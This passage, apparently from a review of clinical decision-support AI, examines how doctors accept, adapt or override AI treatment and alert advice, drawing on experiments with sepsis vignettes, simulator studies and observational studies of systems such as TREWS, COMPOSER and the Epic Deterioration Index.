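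This rule cannot make average outcomes worse than unaided care if three assumptions hold. First, advice must never push doctors toward the opposite decision. Second, doctors must be at least as willing to comply when their own decision would be a mistake as when it would be right, which is not true of the third group in the first table. Third, when doctors receive no advice or reject it, their decisions must be at least as good as before the system was introduced. The designer also needs to know what would have happened under the other option. McLaughlin and Spiess knew this for every applicant in the game, but medical records do not show it.

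### Persuadable doctors and patients who benefit

Zhou (2023), in *Mind the Gap*, treats a recommendation as an encouragement, like a reminder to attend an appointment. For a yes-or-no treatment,

effect of recommending it = increase in the chance of treatment × effect of treatment.

Suppose a drug raises survival by 10 percentage points in one group of patients, but doctors are sceptical and a recommendation raises the share treated by only 5 points. Recommending the drug to 100 such patients saves 0.5 lives on average. In another group the drug raises survival by only 4 points, but a recommendation raises the share treated by 40 points, so recommending it to 100 patients saves 1.6 lives on average. If a hospital can send only a limited number of alerts, it will save more lives by sending them for the second group, although patients in the first have more to gain from the drug.

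Zhou considers this a fairness problem, because people may be hard to reach for reasons unrelated to how much they would benefit. She examined a trial of text messages that reminded people in San Francisco to complete an interview and keep their food assistance. The rank correlation between how much people would benefit and how readily they responded was 0.68 among white recipients and 0.45 among other recipients. The same audit of a treatment system would show whether it mostly changes the care of patients whose doctors are easy to persuade.

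To estimate both factors from data, Zhou assumes that advice affects the outcome only through treatment and that doctors will respond to future recommendations as they did to past ones. She considers the second assumption most suitable for small changes to an existing system. Her main method also assumes no unmeasured confounding, which rules out the private knowledge that made participants in the hiring game better than their algorithm. If the advice is assigned at random, researchers can drop this assumption, but they then learn only about patients whose treatment the advice changed.

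### Why old records cannot reveal the response rule

Before the AI arrived, all three groups of doctors in the first table would have left the same records, with 63 of 100 patients surviving and no advice shown to anyone. More such records, or a better model of the doctors' past choices, would not distinguish the groups. A doctor's past agreement with the AI doesn't establish adherence either, because a doctor who already gives the recommended treatment may still reject advice to give a different one.

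Records from a system in use contain only some of the doctors' responses that an analyst needs. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet note that when the advice matches the doctor's usual treatment, nobody can tell whether the doctor followed it. Most systems also give the same advice whenever the recorded state is the same. The records then show how doctors responded to "add a vasopressor" only for the kinds of patients who got that recommendation, so an analyst has no record of how doctors would respond if a new version extended it to other patients.

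Zhou calculates a range of possible outcomes. Suppose 70% of these other patients survive with the drug and 60% without it, and doctors would give it to between 40% and 90% of them if advised to. Survival would then be between 64% and 69%. The range reflects only uncertainty about how doctors would respond. Survival with and without the drug can be estimated from the records of similar past patients, some of whom received it and some of whom did not, provided there is no unmeasured confounding. Assuming that doctors respond similarly to similar patients can narrow the range.

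A hospital could instead try several recommendation rules, assign each case to one of them at random, and keep the advice that worked best for each type of patient. This works if doctors respond to a given recommendation in the same way whichever rule produced it. McLaughlin and Spiess applied the method to their hiring game, and it selected a third algorithm they had tested, which sometimes gave no recommendation. Participants who used that algorithm made 78.8% correct decisions, compared with 81.6% for those who used the complementary one. If the assumption held, only chance could explain this result. Participants probably interpreted "hire" differently depending on which algorithm recommended it, since they also saw an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Doctors may likewise respond differently to the same recommendation after a hospital updates its AI.

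### What deployment does to new records

Once a system is in use, its advice affects treatment. The behaviour policy in the new records then combines the AI's policy with the doctors' response rule, so analysts need to know which advice the doctor saw, when, and which version of the software produced it.

The final treatment plan alone can be misleading. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that rates clinicians' decisions green, yellow or red at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya. A clinician who gets a red warning must acknowledge it and can then change the decision or keep it. After a change, the tool runs again. A visit may therefore end in green because the clinician's first plan was good, because a warning led to a better plan, or because the clinician gave up a good plan to clear the warning. Penda stored the outputs of each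 run, so an analyst could at least separate the first case from the other two.

Penda also worked on how clinicians responded to the tool. Colleagues coached them in using it, training sessions showed cases where acting on a red warning had improved care, and managers tracked the share of visits "left in red".

Deployment can make off-policy evaluation easier in one respect. If advice makes doctors match the policy more often at each step, many more patients will be treated as it recommends throughout a long stay. But if doctors follow almost every recommendation, the records will contain too few patients who received other treatment to show whether the advice was right.

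Overrides also create a new kind of confounding. Take the second group of doctors, who reject most of the wrong advice, and suppose that right and wrong advice look the same in the records. In the new data, survival will be 76% among patients whose doctors followed the advice and 66% among the rest. Always following the advice would give 71% survival, but an analyst might conclude that it would give 76%, mistakenly crediting the AI for the doctors' judgement in rejecting wrong advice.

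The overrides are also useful information. For the 40 patients whose doctors rejected the advice, following it would have lowered survival from 66% to 63%. The best policy is to let these doctors accept or reject each recommendation, which gives 72% survival overall, while no rule based on the records alone can exceed 71%. *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making* proves a more general result. The best rule that uses both the recorded data and the clinician's intended treatment does at least as well as the best rule that uses only the data. The gain can be considerable when there is unmeasured confounding and is zero otherwise.

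Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026), in *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes*, extend the idea to a series of decisions. They warn that even the best rule from a large, perfectly executed randomised experiment may do worse than clinicians who know something the experiment did not record. Clinicians' intentions are hard to collect over time because, if an algorithm decides anyway, clinicians have little reason to think carefully about what they would have done, and their answers may become unreliable after repeated contradictions. Laurendeau and colleagues therefore let clinicians treat the patient until switching to the algorithm is expected to help. The algorithm then uses the clinicians' earlier choices as data. This is not an advisory system, because the algorithm has the final say, but advisory systems also face the problem of recording honest intentions.

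*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes training the recommender on clinicians' overrides, so that its advice reflects their judgement and they override it less often. This would work well with the second group of doctors. In the third group, nearly all of the 40 overrides rejected correct advice, so a system trained to imitate them would get worse. A developer needs the outcomes, or at least the doctors' reasons, to know which kind of override the system is learning from.

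The response rule also changes with experience. Suppose doctors start out like the second group, come to trust the system, and after a year follow 95% of its advice, whether right or wrong. Adherence rises from 60% to 95%, but survival falls from 72% to 70.6%. If they instead tire of the alerts and follow a random 20% of them, survival falls to 64.6%. An analyst who pools the year's records will estimate an average behaviour policy that may not match how doctors behaved in any month.

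Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, separate the effect of seeing advice for the first time from the further effect of getting used to it. They also define a "skilling effect", the effect of past exposure on decisions made without advice. The Polish colonoscopy study suggested this kind of effect. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed, in medicine and elsewhere, only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use.

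Experience doesn't necessarily make doctors better at judging the advice. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) models people who learn through repeated use how to interpret the information an algorithm selects for them, but such learning requires feedback. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which a doctor learns the truth only after acting, for example by taking a biopsy. Even if the doctor reasons correctly from the available evidence, they may never find out how accurate the machine is and may overrule it indefinitely.

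Retraining can then build the system's own influence into its next version. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) uses the term "model feedback loop" for cases where training or validation data depend on decisions that followed earlier predictions. In treatment, such a loop undermines the advice to keep new policies close to current practice. If doctors follow a wrong recommendation often enough, it becomes current practice. It then has plenty of overlap and a large effective sample size, so a method that avoids rare treatments will no longer exclude it. A developer can guard against this by keeping pre-deployment records separate and storing each recommendation with the doctor's first plan and final decision.

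## Experiments on how clinicians use treatment advice

Researchers can study how clinicians respond to advice by showing them a recommendation and seeing what they prescribe. Most of these experiments use vignettes, which are written descriptions of patients. Many clinicians can then choose a treatment for the same patient, some with advice and some without, without putting anyone at risk.

The sepsis study that Sivaraman and colleagues reported in October 2026 is especially useful because it evaluates the same system first on past records and then with physicians.

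### Good on average, weaker in complex cases

The system is simpler than the AI Clinician. For each patient, it finds the 100 most similar four-hour periods in past records, groups them by treatment, and calculates the share of patients in each group who died in hospital. It recommends the treatment with the lowest mortality. The 12 possible treatments combine one of four fluid options (none, up to a litre, more than a litre, or a diuretic) with one of three vasopressor options (none, one, or several).

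Using weighted importance sampling, the researchers estimated that this policy outperformed the treating doctors by 2.97 points overall. They then repeated the estimate for four overlapping groups of patients with complex or severe cases.

| Patients with | AI's score minus doctors' | Change in this gap from other patients (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Very different plausible treatments | −1.43 | −4.83 (−8.11 to −1.29) |
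| Abnormal results in at least five body systems | −2.98 | −6.00 (−9.73 to −1.42) |
| Four or more plausible treatments | −1.70 | −4.78 (−8.56 to 0.82) |
| A SOFA score of 10 or more | +2.37 | −0.14 (−4.26 to 3.19) |

The AI's advantage disappeared in the first three groups, but not among patients with severe organ failure, so the problem seems to be complexity rather than severity. These estimates are fragile, because stays averaged 30 four-hour periods and the researchers had to cap the largest weights. None of the four differences in the middle column was statistically significant. Still, the results were a reason to test the advice on complex patients, for whom guidelines help doctors least.

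### The experiment with 228 physicians

The researchers based six vignettes on real patients. "Margaret Kim", for example, was a 63-year-old woman with a kidney infection. Her blood pressure was 71/53 after a litre of fluid, she had faint crackles in her lungs, and her laboratory results were not back yet. Low blood pressure is a reason to give more fluid, but the crackles could mean fluid was already collecting in her lungs. Physicians chose among 14 to 16 plans for the next four hours. Some plans were conditional, such as giving fluid and adding a vasopressor only if the fluid did not work.

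The panel of five specialists had rated every plan from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help), and the top-rated plans for each patient counted as optimal. The specialists, too, often found the plans hard to judge. They had to discuss 28 of the 88 plans because their first ratings were so far apart, and for some patients the best plan scored only 5.

The researchers randomly assigned each physician one of three kinds of advice: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. They expected the less prescriptive kinds to protect physicians from bad advice. Each physician treated four to six patients, one of them without advice.

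| Advice shown | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if always followed (simulated) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| Single recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The single recommendation led to significantly better decisions than advice on which options to avoid (odds ratio 2.08, 95% confidence interval 1.39 to 3.12). A hospital would care more about the comparison with no advice, but that result is less certain. The odds ratio was 1.69 (1.10 to 2.58), with a p-value of 0.077 after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers had planned to analyse the full seven-point ratings, but switched to the share of optimal choices because it was easier to interpret. The planned analysis gave an odds ratio of 1.22 (0.89 to 1.67).

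It is therefore unclear whether the advice improved decisions. There is much stronger evidence that physicians did better than the advice they received, although that comparison was exploratory.

### Measuring advice adaptation

A figure of 31.8% implies that the single recommendation was optimal for about two of the six patients. Physicians did better than this without simply ignoring it. To see how, the researchers arranged the plans on a grid, with fluids along one side and vasopressors along the other, and sorted every choice into three groups:

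- **Mentioned:** the plan the AI recommended.
- **Adjacent:** a plan that was the same for one treatment and one step away for the other. If the AI recommended one vasopressor and no fluid, then one vasopressor with up to a litre of fluid was adjacent.
- **Other:** any plan further away.

Some physicians would have chosen the mentioned or adjacent plans anyway, so the researchers compared these choices with those of unaided physicians.

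| Choice | Unaided | With a single recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned plan | 8.0% | 26.8% |
| Adjacent plan, when the advice was good | 48.7% | 21.3% |
| Adjacent plan, when the advice was poor | 25.5% | 38.8% |

The increase in mentioned plans did not differ significantly between good and poor advice, so some physicians probably copied poor recommendations. Adjacent plans became less common when the advice was good and more common when it was poor. The increase with poor advice was not significant by itself (p = 0.09), but it differed significantly from the decrease with good advice. When the advice was poor, adjacent plans were far more likely to be optimal than plans further away.

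It seems that poor advice drew many physicians towards the AI's plan, but some chose a plan one step short of it, which was often the better one. In Margaret Kim's case, physicians who saw the recommendation chose a conditional vasopressor plan 24 percentage points more often than unaided physicians did. The AI could not have recommended that plan because none of its 12 options was conditional.

This is the best evidence so far for advice adaptation, but it is indirect. The researchers added the analysis after collecting the data. No physician treated the same patient both with and without advice, so the researchers inferred adaptation from differences between groups. The benefit also depended on the cases, because the poor recommendations were often close to the best plan. If the best plan had been on the opposite side of the grid, moving towards the AI's plan would have made the decision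 worse.

Physicians responded differently to the other two kinds of advice. When the AI suggested poor options to consider, physicians chose one of them 17.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% without advice, and they did not move towards adjacent plans. When the AI wrongly warned against good plans, physicians chose those plans 4.1% of the time instead of 15.5%.

Physicians' comments offer a possible explanation. Seven wrote that the advice had made them think again about the patient, and five of the seven had seen a single recommendation. One "felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision". Seven comments are weak evidence, and if the benefit came from feeling watched, it might fade as physicians got used to the system.

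### Thinking aloud

The idea of adaptation came partly from the 2023 think-aloud study by Sivaraman and colleagues, which used a rebuilt version of the AI Clinician. Seven clinicians ignored the advice, twelve negotiated over parts of it, and others fell into two smaller groups.

Three clinicians accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole. They accepted it in three of their nine decisions, mostly when they were unsure what to do. One was "ambivalent" about a patient with slightly low blood pressure and followed the AI, but dismissed its vasopressor dose for another patient. The last two clinicians relied on the AI, accepting at least part of its advice every time.

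Agreement with the AI was a poor measure of its influence. Clinicians chose the same direction as the AI for both fluids and vasopressors in about 42% of decisions with advice, compared with 33% without it. Agreement with the usual choice of unaided senior physicians fell from 63% without advice to 50% with it. Clinicians who saw the advice departed from that usual choice in 36 decisions, but fully matched the AI in only six of them. The advice may have moved them away from standard treatment without leading them to adopt the AI's full plan.

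These differences could be due to chance, because the study included only 24 unaided decisions. The researchers also chose patients for whom the AI disagreed with common practice, and nobody rated the quality of the decisions, so the study could not show whether negotiating helped. Explanations of the advice made clinicians rate it as more useful and feel more confident, but did not noticeably change how often they agreed with it.

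### Recognising unsafe advice

In the simulator study by Festor and colleagues, each doctor treated six patients. The researchers made up all the AI's recommendations, of which four were safe and two were unsafe because they called for far too much or too little of a drug. After choosing their own doses, doctors said whether they would stop the AI's dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

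The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (95% confidence interval 75% to 91%) and 29% of the safe ones. The study's abstract gives 92% for unsafe advice, but this includes doctors who asked for a second opinion instead of stopping the dose. Junior doctors asked for one much more often than senior doctors (70% against 28%), so the 92% figure depends on a senior colleague being available.

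Doctors in the simulator also stopped some safe recommendations, and these false alarms matter when unsafe advice is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are unsafe and doctors respond as they did in the simulator. They would stop about 42 unsafe recommendations and 276 safe ones, and let 8 or 9 unsafe ones through. Nearly nine in ten of the stopped recommendations would be safe. Doctors might also be less watchful in practice if unsafe advice were this rare than they were in the experiment, where a third of the recommendations were unsafe.

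Doctors who would stop a recommended dose may still be influenced by the recommendation. Unsafe recommendations did not differ significantly from safe ones on the influence score defined earlier. Doctors looked at the AI's screen more often when the advice was unsafe, but they did not look more at its explanations, the patient's chart or the monitor.

In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, a researcher playing the bedside nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. This persuaded two of the 38 doctors, both junior, to let an unsafe dose go ahead. The unsafe doses were extreme, so these results probably overstate how well doctors would detect ordinary errors, such as a dose that is moderately wrong for a particular patient.

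### When wrong advice does harm

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) had earlier found evidence that poor advice can make decisions worse. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, they asked 220 clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Five experts had rated 24 drugs for each patient as a poor, fair or best choice, worth 0, 0.5 or 1 point. Each clinician made five decisions without advice, eight with a correct recommendation and four with an incorrect one. The recommendations were made up, but the clinicians believed they came from real models.

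| Advice | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.357 |
| Correct | 0.384 |
| Incorrect | 0.299 |
| All advice combined | 0.356 |

Incorrect advice lowered the score by a statistically significant amount, but the gain from correct advice was not significant. Following every correct recommendation would have raised the score from 0.357 to 1, and clinicians achieved about 4% of that possible gain. Following every incorrect one would have lowered it to 0, and they suffered about 16% of that possible loss. Their confidence was almost the same in all three conditions, so they apparently didn't notice the difference. The average score was lowest, at 0.262, when incorrect advice came with a short explanation listing features of the patient's history.

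A clinician who always followed the advice would have scored 0.667, almost twice what the clinicians achieved with it. The experiment's design fixed the 0.667 by making eight of the 12 recommendations correct, but the gap still shows how much clinicians can lose by rejecting advice that is usually right.

The sizes of these effects may be unreliable. Jacobs and colleagues recruited participants through social media and paid them with a $20 gift card. Some of those who described themselves as extremely familiar with machine learning may not have been trying, since as a group they chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, about as often as someone picking at random from 24 drugs.

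Clinicians can also rely heavily on a model's predictions before they know whether it is reliable. Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, gave 32 physicians fictional results from a randomised trial and a predictive model for 12 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. When the two disagreed, most physicians moved towards the treatment supported by the model's predictions, often before seeing how researchers had trained or tested the model. Most could not describe this information after reading it, which left them poorly placed to judge when to trust the model. Moving towards the model's predictions was sometimes reasonable, because some of the patients would have been too ill to join the trial.

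### When rejecting advice costs accuracy

The sepsis physicians did better than their AI, but its advice was weak. Diagnostic studies show what can happen when the AI is more accurate than the clinicians. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) re-analysed 8,723 judgements from two earlier studies, one of chest X-rays and one of melanoma. In both, clinicians judged cases with and without AI, and the data included the model's own predictions.

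The score for each read was 1 − (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of disease and y is 1 if the patient has it and 0 if not. A clinician who gives a patient with melanoma an 80% probability of disease scores 0.96, and one who gives 30% scores 0.51. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between unaided clinicians' scores and the model's closed when clinicians were given the AI.

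| Setting | Assisted clinician minus clinician alone | Assisted clinician minus model alone | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, design 2, no patient history | +0.0056 | −0.0175 | 24% |
| Chest X-ray, design 2, with history | +0.0024 | −0.0143 | 14% |
| Chest X-ray, design 3, no history | +0.0185 | −0.0246 | 43% |
| Chest X-ray, design 3, with history | +0.0106 | −0.0157 | 40% |
| Melanoma, AI | +0.0836 | −0.0206 | 80% |
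| Melanoma, AI with explanations | +0.0713 | −0.0328 | 68% |

In all six settings, assisted clinicians did better than clinicians alone and worse than the model alone. These results come from only two studies, so they are weaker evidence than results from six separate studies would be. Judging by the reported standard errors, assisted clinicians clearly did better than unaided ones in four settings and clearly did worse than the model in five. Some clinicians saw the same case more than once, so an earlier reading may have affected a later one.

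This does not mean that doctors should always follow treatment advice. Researchers can check a model's diagnoses before anyone relies on it, but nobody has established that an AI chooses better doses of fluids and vasopressors than doctors do. A clinician treating a patient may also know things the AI does not, and has more opportunity to learn about the patient than someone reading an image for a study.

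Advice can help considerably when clinicians need to remember what a guideline recommends. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) had nine primary care physicians write plans for 200 scenarios covering diagnosis, tests, treatment and complications. The share of plans that fully met the guidance rose from 50.5% to 70.0% with AI assistance, mainly because physicians left out fewer necessary steps.

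The scenarios and marking criteria came from the same medical reference work, and a language model did the marking after the researchers calibrated it against physicians' ratings. The result therefore measures agreement with published guidance, not whether a doctor was right to depart from it for a particular patient. Bergamaschi and colleagues note that doctors often have good reasons to do so.

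### What vignettes leave out

No one knows whether Margaret Kim would have been more likely to survive with the specialists' preferred plan. Expert ratings are a sensible substitute for outcomes when experts know the answer, but developers of sepsis systems hope to improve on expert practice. If an AI recommended a better treatment than the specialists did, this kind of experiment would count the recommendation as a mistake.

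A vignette also usually ends after one decision. On a ward, a doctor can give some fluid, come back an hour later and change the plan. This may correct a bad recommendation before it does much harm. The doctor can also do the bedside tests that clinicians in the 2023 study wanted.

Workload is different too. Physicians in the 2026 experiment took a median of 106 seconds per case and had no other patients, and the doctors in the simulator had no time pressure. In the 2023 study, clinicians rated cases as about one point harder on a seven-point scale when they saw the AI's alternative treatments than when they saw no advice. Even advice that improves a decision may take attention away from another patient.

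Nobody in these experiments had to answer for a death or explain in a medical record why they had rejected the AI's advice. How this biases the results is unclear, because fear of blame could make doctors follow advice they doubt or make them more careful about accepting it. Stopping a safe dose also has no consequences in a simulator, but could delay treatment on a ward.

The averages are hard to apply to a hospital because several of these experiments deliberately included many cases with poor advice. In the past records used for the 2026 study, by contrast, the AI agreed with the treating doctors on vasopressors 90.5% of the time and on fluids 67.6% of the time, so it would have had little to change in many routine decisions. The participants were also volunteers. Of the 1,691 physicians on the recruitment lists, 247 took part, most of them from university hospitals.

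Finally, the experiments were too short to show lasting habits. Half of the sepsis physicians finished within 18 minutes. Jacobs and colleagues told participants that each recommendation came from a different model, so participants could not learn how much to trust any one model.

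## Observational studies of systems in use

Once a hospital starts using a system, its records include what happened to real patients after clinicians saw the advice, which vignettes leave out. Researchers have mostly analysed these records in two ways. A before-and-after study compares patients treated before and after the hospital started using the system. A responder comparison includes only patients for whom the system raised an alert or gave advice, and compares those whose clinicians acted on it with those whose clinicians did not.

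If nothing else changed, a before-and-after study would estimate the value when offered minus the value of current care. A responder comparison cannot estimate this difference, because every patient in it was treated with the system running.

Most of this evidence comes from alerts rather than treatment policies, and it is scarce even for alerts. The 2025 review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only three of 11 studies of sepsis alerts had measured clinical outcomes in practice: a before-and-after study, a responder comparison and a randomised trial.

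### Before and after

Mortality can fall after a system is launched because of the season, new staff or another improvement programme, or because doctors diagnose more people. Suppose 20 of 100 patients with sepsis die. An alert then prompts doctors to diagnose 25 milder cases they would have missed, and one of those patients dies. Mortality drops from 20% to 16.8% (21 of 125), although no lives were saved. Diagnosis rates do change a lot. Biesack (2026), in *Beyond the Alert*, reports that sepsis hospitalisations in Massachusetts more than tripled in a decade, and asks how much of the increase reflects changes in documentation.

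COMPOSER, a neural network used at the University of California San Diego, estimates every hour whether an emergency patient will develop sepsis within four hours. If the risk is high, a nurse who opens the patient's chart sees an alert. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 23 months before the launch in December 2022 with 1,152 from the five months after it.

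Hospital mortality was 10.3% before the alert and 9.5% after, a difference of 0.8 percentage points, which is well within the range of chance. The researchers estimated a larger reduction because they compared the 9.5% with a forecast of what mortality would have been without the alert. They based the forecast on the earlier months and adjusted for the season, the number of patients, their age and illness, and other factors. The forecast was 11.4% (95% interval 9.8% to 13.0%), which makes the reduction 1.9 points (0.3 to 3.5), or 22 lives.

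More than half of the estimated benefit therefore comes from a forecast that mortality would have risen. Adjusting for the season makes sense because the period after launch ran from December to April, and sepsis outcomes tend to be worse in winter. But the model was fitted to data from only two earlier winters, both during the pandemic and one of them incomplete.

Patients counted as having sepsis only if they had a blood culture and at least four days of intravenous antibiotics, and an alert can prompt doctors to order both. The number of patients who met this definition rose from 7.2 to 7.9 a day, while deaths among them stayed at about 0.75 a day. Winter may explain the increase in patients. The two groups had the same median SOFA score and lactate level, so there is no clear sign that the alert added milder cases to the count.

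The alerts alone also seem unlikely to have saved 22 lives. Nurses received about 235 alerts a month, and in earlier tests only 20% of alerts were for patients with sepsis. If that was still true, about 225 patients with sepsis triggered an alert in the five months, and the system would have had to save one in ten of them. Some of the benefit may have come from the preparations, which included education sessions and regular feedback for nurses. Boussina and colleagues suggest that the launch may also have made staff more aware of sepsis. They know of no other improvement programme at the time, but they had no comparison hospital, and mortality fell significantly at only one of the two sites.

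The results of a larger before-and-after study, by Nahass and colleagues (2026) in *NEJM AI*, have more competing explanations. The study examined the Epic Deterioration Index, which scores a hospital patient's risk of rapidly getting worse on a scale from 0 to 100. When a patient's score reached the highest band, the system automatically notified the rapid response team, the critical care staff who assess patients in danger on the wards. According to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, the study covered 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 New Jersey hospitals. Mortality fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and the share of hospital stays in which staff called the team rose from 25.3% to 37.5%.

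These figures amount to a 24% fall in the odds of death, or 18% after adjustment for patients' recorded risk, so the later patients were probably somewhat less ill. After adjustment, there were still about three fewer deaths per 100 patients, with 12 more team calls. If the extra calls alone explain the fall in deaths, more than one in four of them saved a life, although transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. Part of the benefit could have come from earlier visits to patients the team would have seen anyway.

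Other changes could account for more of the reduction in mortality. RWJBarnabas Health, which runs the hospitals, was trying to reduce deaths in several ways at once. Cheney (2024), in *RWJBarnabas Initiatives Reduce Hospital Mortality Rate by 20%*, lists a sepsis alert with a standard set of orders, reviews of patients' deaths, and work on intensive care staffing and beds. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the group was also completing a move to the Epic record system, which could change how completely staff record a patient's condition. An executive told Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) that the hospitals organised teams to respond to the AI system's alerts as they introduced it. The researchers credit the whole package, and one senior author attributed the benefit to "the partnership around the algorithm" rather than the algorithm itself.

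Because the rollout was staggered, researchers could separate some of these effects. The group piloted the index at its main hospital in May 2023, added three more hospitals later that year and went live everywhere in March 2024. Researchers could compare hospitals that had started using the index with hospitals that had not, in the same months. This comparison removes the effect of winter or of any programme that all the hospitals adopted together.

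Another option is to compare patients who score just above and just below the alert's threshold, a method called regression discontinuity. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* used it to study the same index on four general medicine units of an academic hospital. The two groups are almost equally ill, but only patients above the threshold trigger an alert, so a sudden change in outcomes at the threshold is probably due to the alert and the response to it. Staff training and other hospital-wide changes affect both groups, so they can't explain the difference.

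According to The Hospitalist, the alerts were associated with fewer escalations of care but not with lower mortality. This result applies only to patients near the threshold, and a study of four units could easily miss a modest effect on deaths. In this threshold study, a call to the rapid response team counted as an escalation, and so as a bad outcome, whereas in the New Jersey study of the same index, the hospitals wanted more calls.

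### Prompt and late responses: TREWS

The best-known responder comparison is a study of the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied its use in five hospitals, where it monitored 590,736 patients. They analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system flagged before they received antibiotics, and compared those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with the rest.

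After adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower with prompt confirmation (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%, according to the review *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*. That is about 14% mortality instead of 18%. The review notes that confounding may remain because nobody randomised the clinicians' responses. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, describes the study less carefully, as a "prospective multisite trial" that showed reduced mortality.

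As in a concordance analysis, a prompt response can look beneficial even if it does nothing. Clinicians may confirm alerts quickly for patients with typical signs of sepsis and hesitate over those with a confusing mixture of illnesses, who are more likely to die. Understaffing can have the same effect, because clinicians on overstretched wards leave alerts unanswered and may also provide worse care in other ways. The bias can also be in the opposite direction if clinicians respond fastest to the patients who look most ill.

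Timing creates a separate problem, because a patient has to live long enough to get a response. Suppose that responding has no effect, and that 20 of 1,020 patients die within three hours, before any clinician has confirmed the alert. Clinicians respond promptly to half of the remaining 1,000, and 15% of each half die later. Mortality is 15% with a prompt response and 18.3% (95 of 520) without one, because all 20 early deaths fall into the second group. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias. Researchers can avoid it by starting follow-up three hours after the alert and leaving out patients who have already died. The bias is small if very early deaths are rare, so with 5 instead of 20, the gap would be less than one percentage point.

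Adams and colleagues dealt with part of this by excluding patients who already had antibiotics, since doctors had recognised and begun to treat them without the alert. They also measured the response from the time of the alert, which gave both groups the same starting point, so earlier detection did not by itself make survival look longer. They then adjusted for how patients presented and how ill they were.

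By the E-value formula given earlier, an unrecorded factor could still explain the whole association if it had a risk ratio of 1.76 with both prompt confirmation and death. A factor with a risk ratio of 1.44 with each could make the result statistically insignificant. Diagnostic uncertainty could plausibly be that strong, since it delays a response and often accompanies serious illness.

Even if prompt confirmation itself lowers mortality by 3.3 points, the benefit of having TREWS is smaller, because clinicians would have recognised many of these patients promptly without it. The benefit comes only from the increase in prompt responses, and to measure that, researchers need to know what would have happened without TREWS. At some hospitals, clinicians would still have had some automated help. The hospital in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, an interview study with 20 TREWS users,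 had a simpler sepsis alert before TREWS replaced it.

The comparison has one important advantage over the AI Clinician's concordance analysis. The clinicians had seen the alert, so it could have caused the response.

### Harmful advice and declining use

Studies of systems in use can also measure how often the advice is harmful and whether clinicians catch it. Agweyu and colleagues (2026, *Nature Health*) did this for a language-model tool in 16 Kenyan primary care clinics. According to the summary in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026), the tool's guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, but it gave harmful advice in 7.8% of encounters. The most common problems were inappropriate medication (46.2%) and leaving out a critical possible diagnosis (31.6%). Clinicians fully or partly adopted the harmful advice in 59% of those encounters.

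Of 1,000 visits, 78 would include harmful advice. Clinicians would adopt at least part of it in 46 of those visits and reject it in the other 32 (41%), whereas doctors in the simulator study by Festor and colleagues would have stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations. The simulator's unsafe doses were extreme, which made them easier to notice. A missing diagnosis is especially hard to catch because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

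Some of these clinicians may have planned to prescribe the same inappropriate drug before they saw the advice. In those cases, the tool failed to correct a mistake but did not cause it.

Follow-up found no adverse outcomes from the adopted advice. This is only partly reassuring, because serious harm may be rare even after a bad decision. If reviewers followed 100 such patients and found no harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. The figures also don't show whether the tool helps patients overall. That requires a comparison with care without the tool, as in the two studies of AI Consult's effects in Kenya.

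A tool can also have little effect because clinicians stop opening it. A 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* tested SHAKED, a system built on several language models, for four weeks in a large emergency department where only one of two parallel units had access to it. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that use fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Each further hour on shift reduced the odds that a doctor would open the tool by 28% (odds ratio 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.83). At that rate, a doctor who used it for 68% of patients at the start of a shift would use it for about 36% four hours later.

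Yesil attributes the overall decline to fatigue, but fatigue within a shift does not explain why doctors used the tool less in the fourth week than in the first, unless their shifts got longer. The novelty may also have worn off, or doctors may have decided that the tool was not worth the time. Reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as appropriate, so obvious errors probably weren't the main cause.

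Doctors also used SHAKED selectively, with the odds of use about three times as high for radiology consultations. Comparing patients by whether doctors opened the tool would mix its effect with those of the type of case and the time of the shift. Comparing the two units avoids this, as long as they treated similar patients. Among 1,138 patients, the average stay was 4.9 hours in both units. This is a fair measure of what access to the tool achieved in those four weeks, but with use as low as 30%, it is little evidence of what the tool could achieve if doctors kept using it.

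### Override logs

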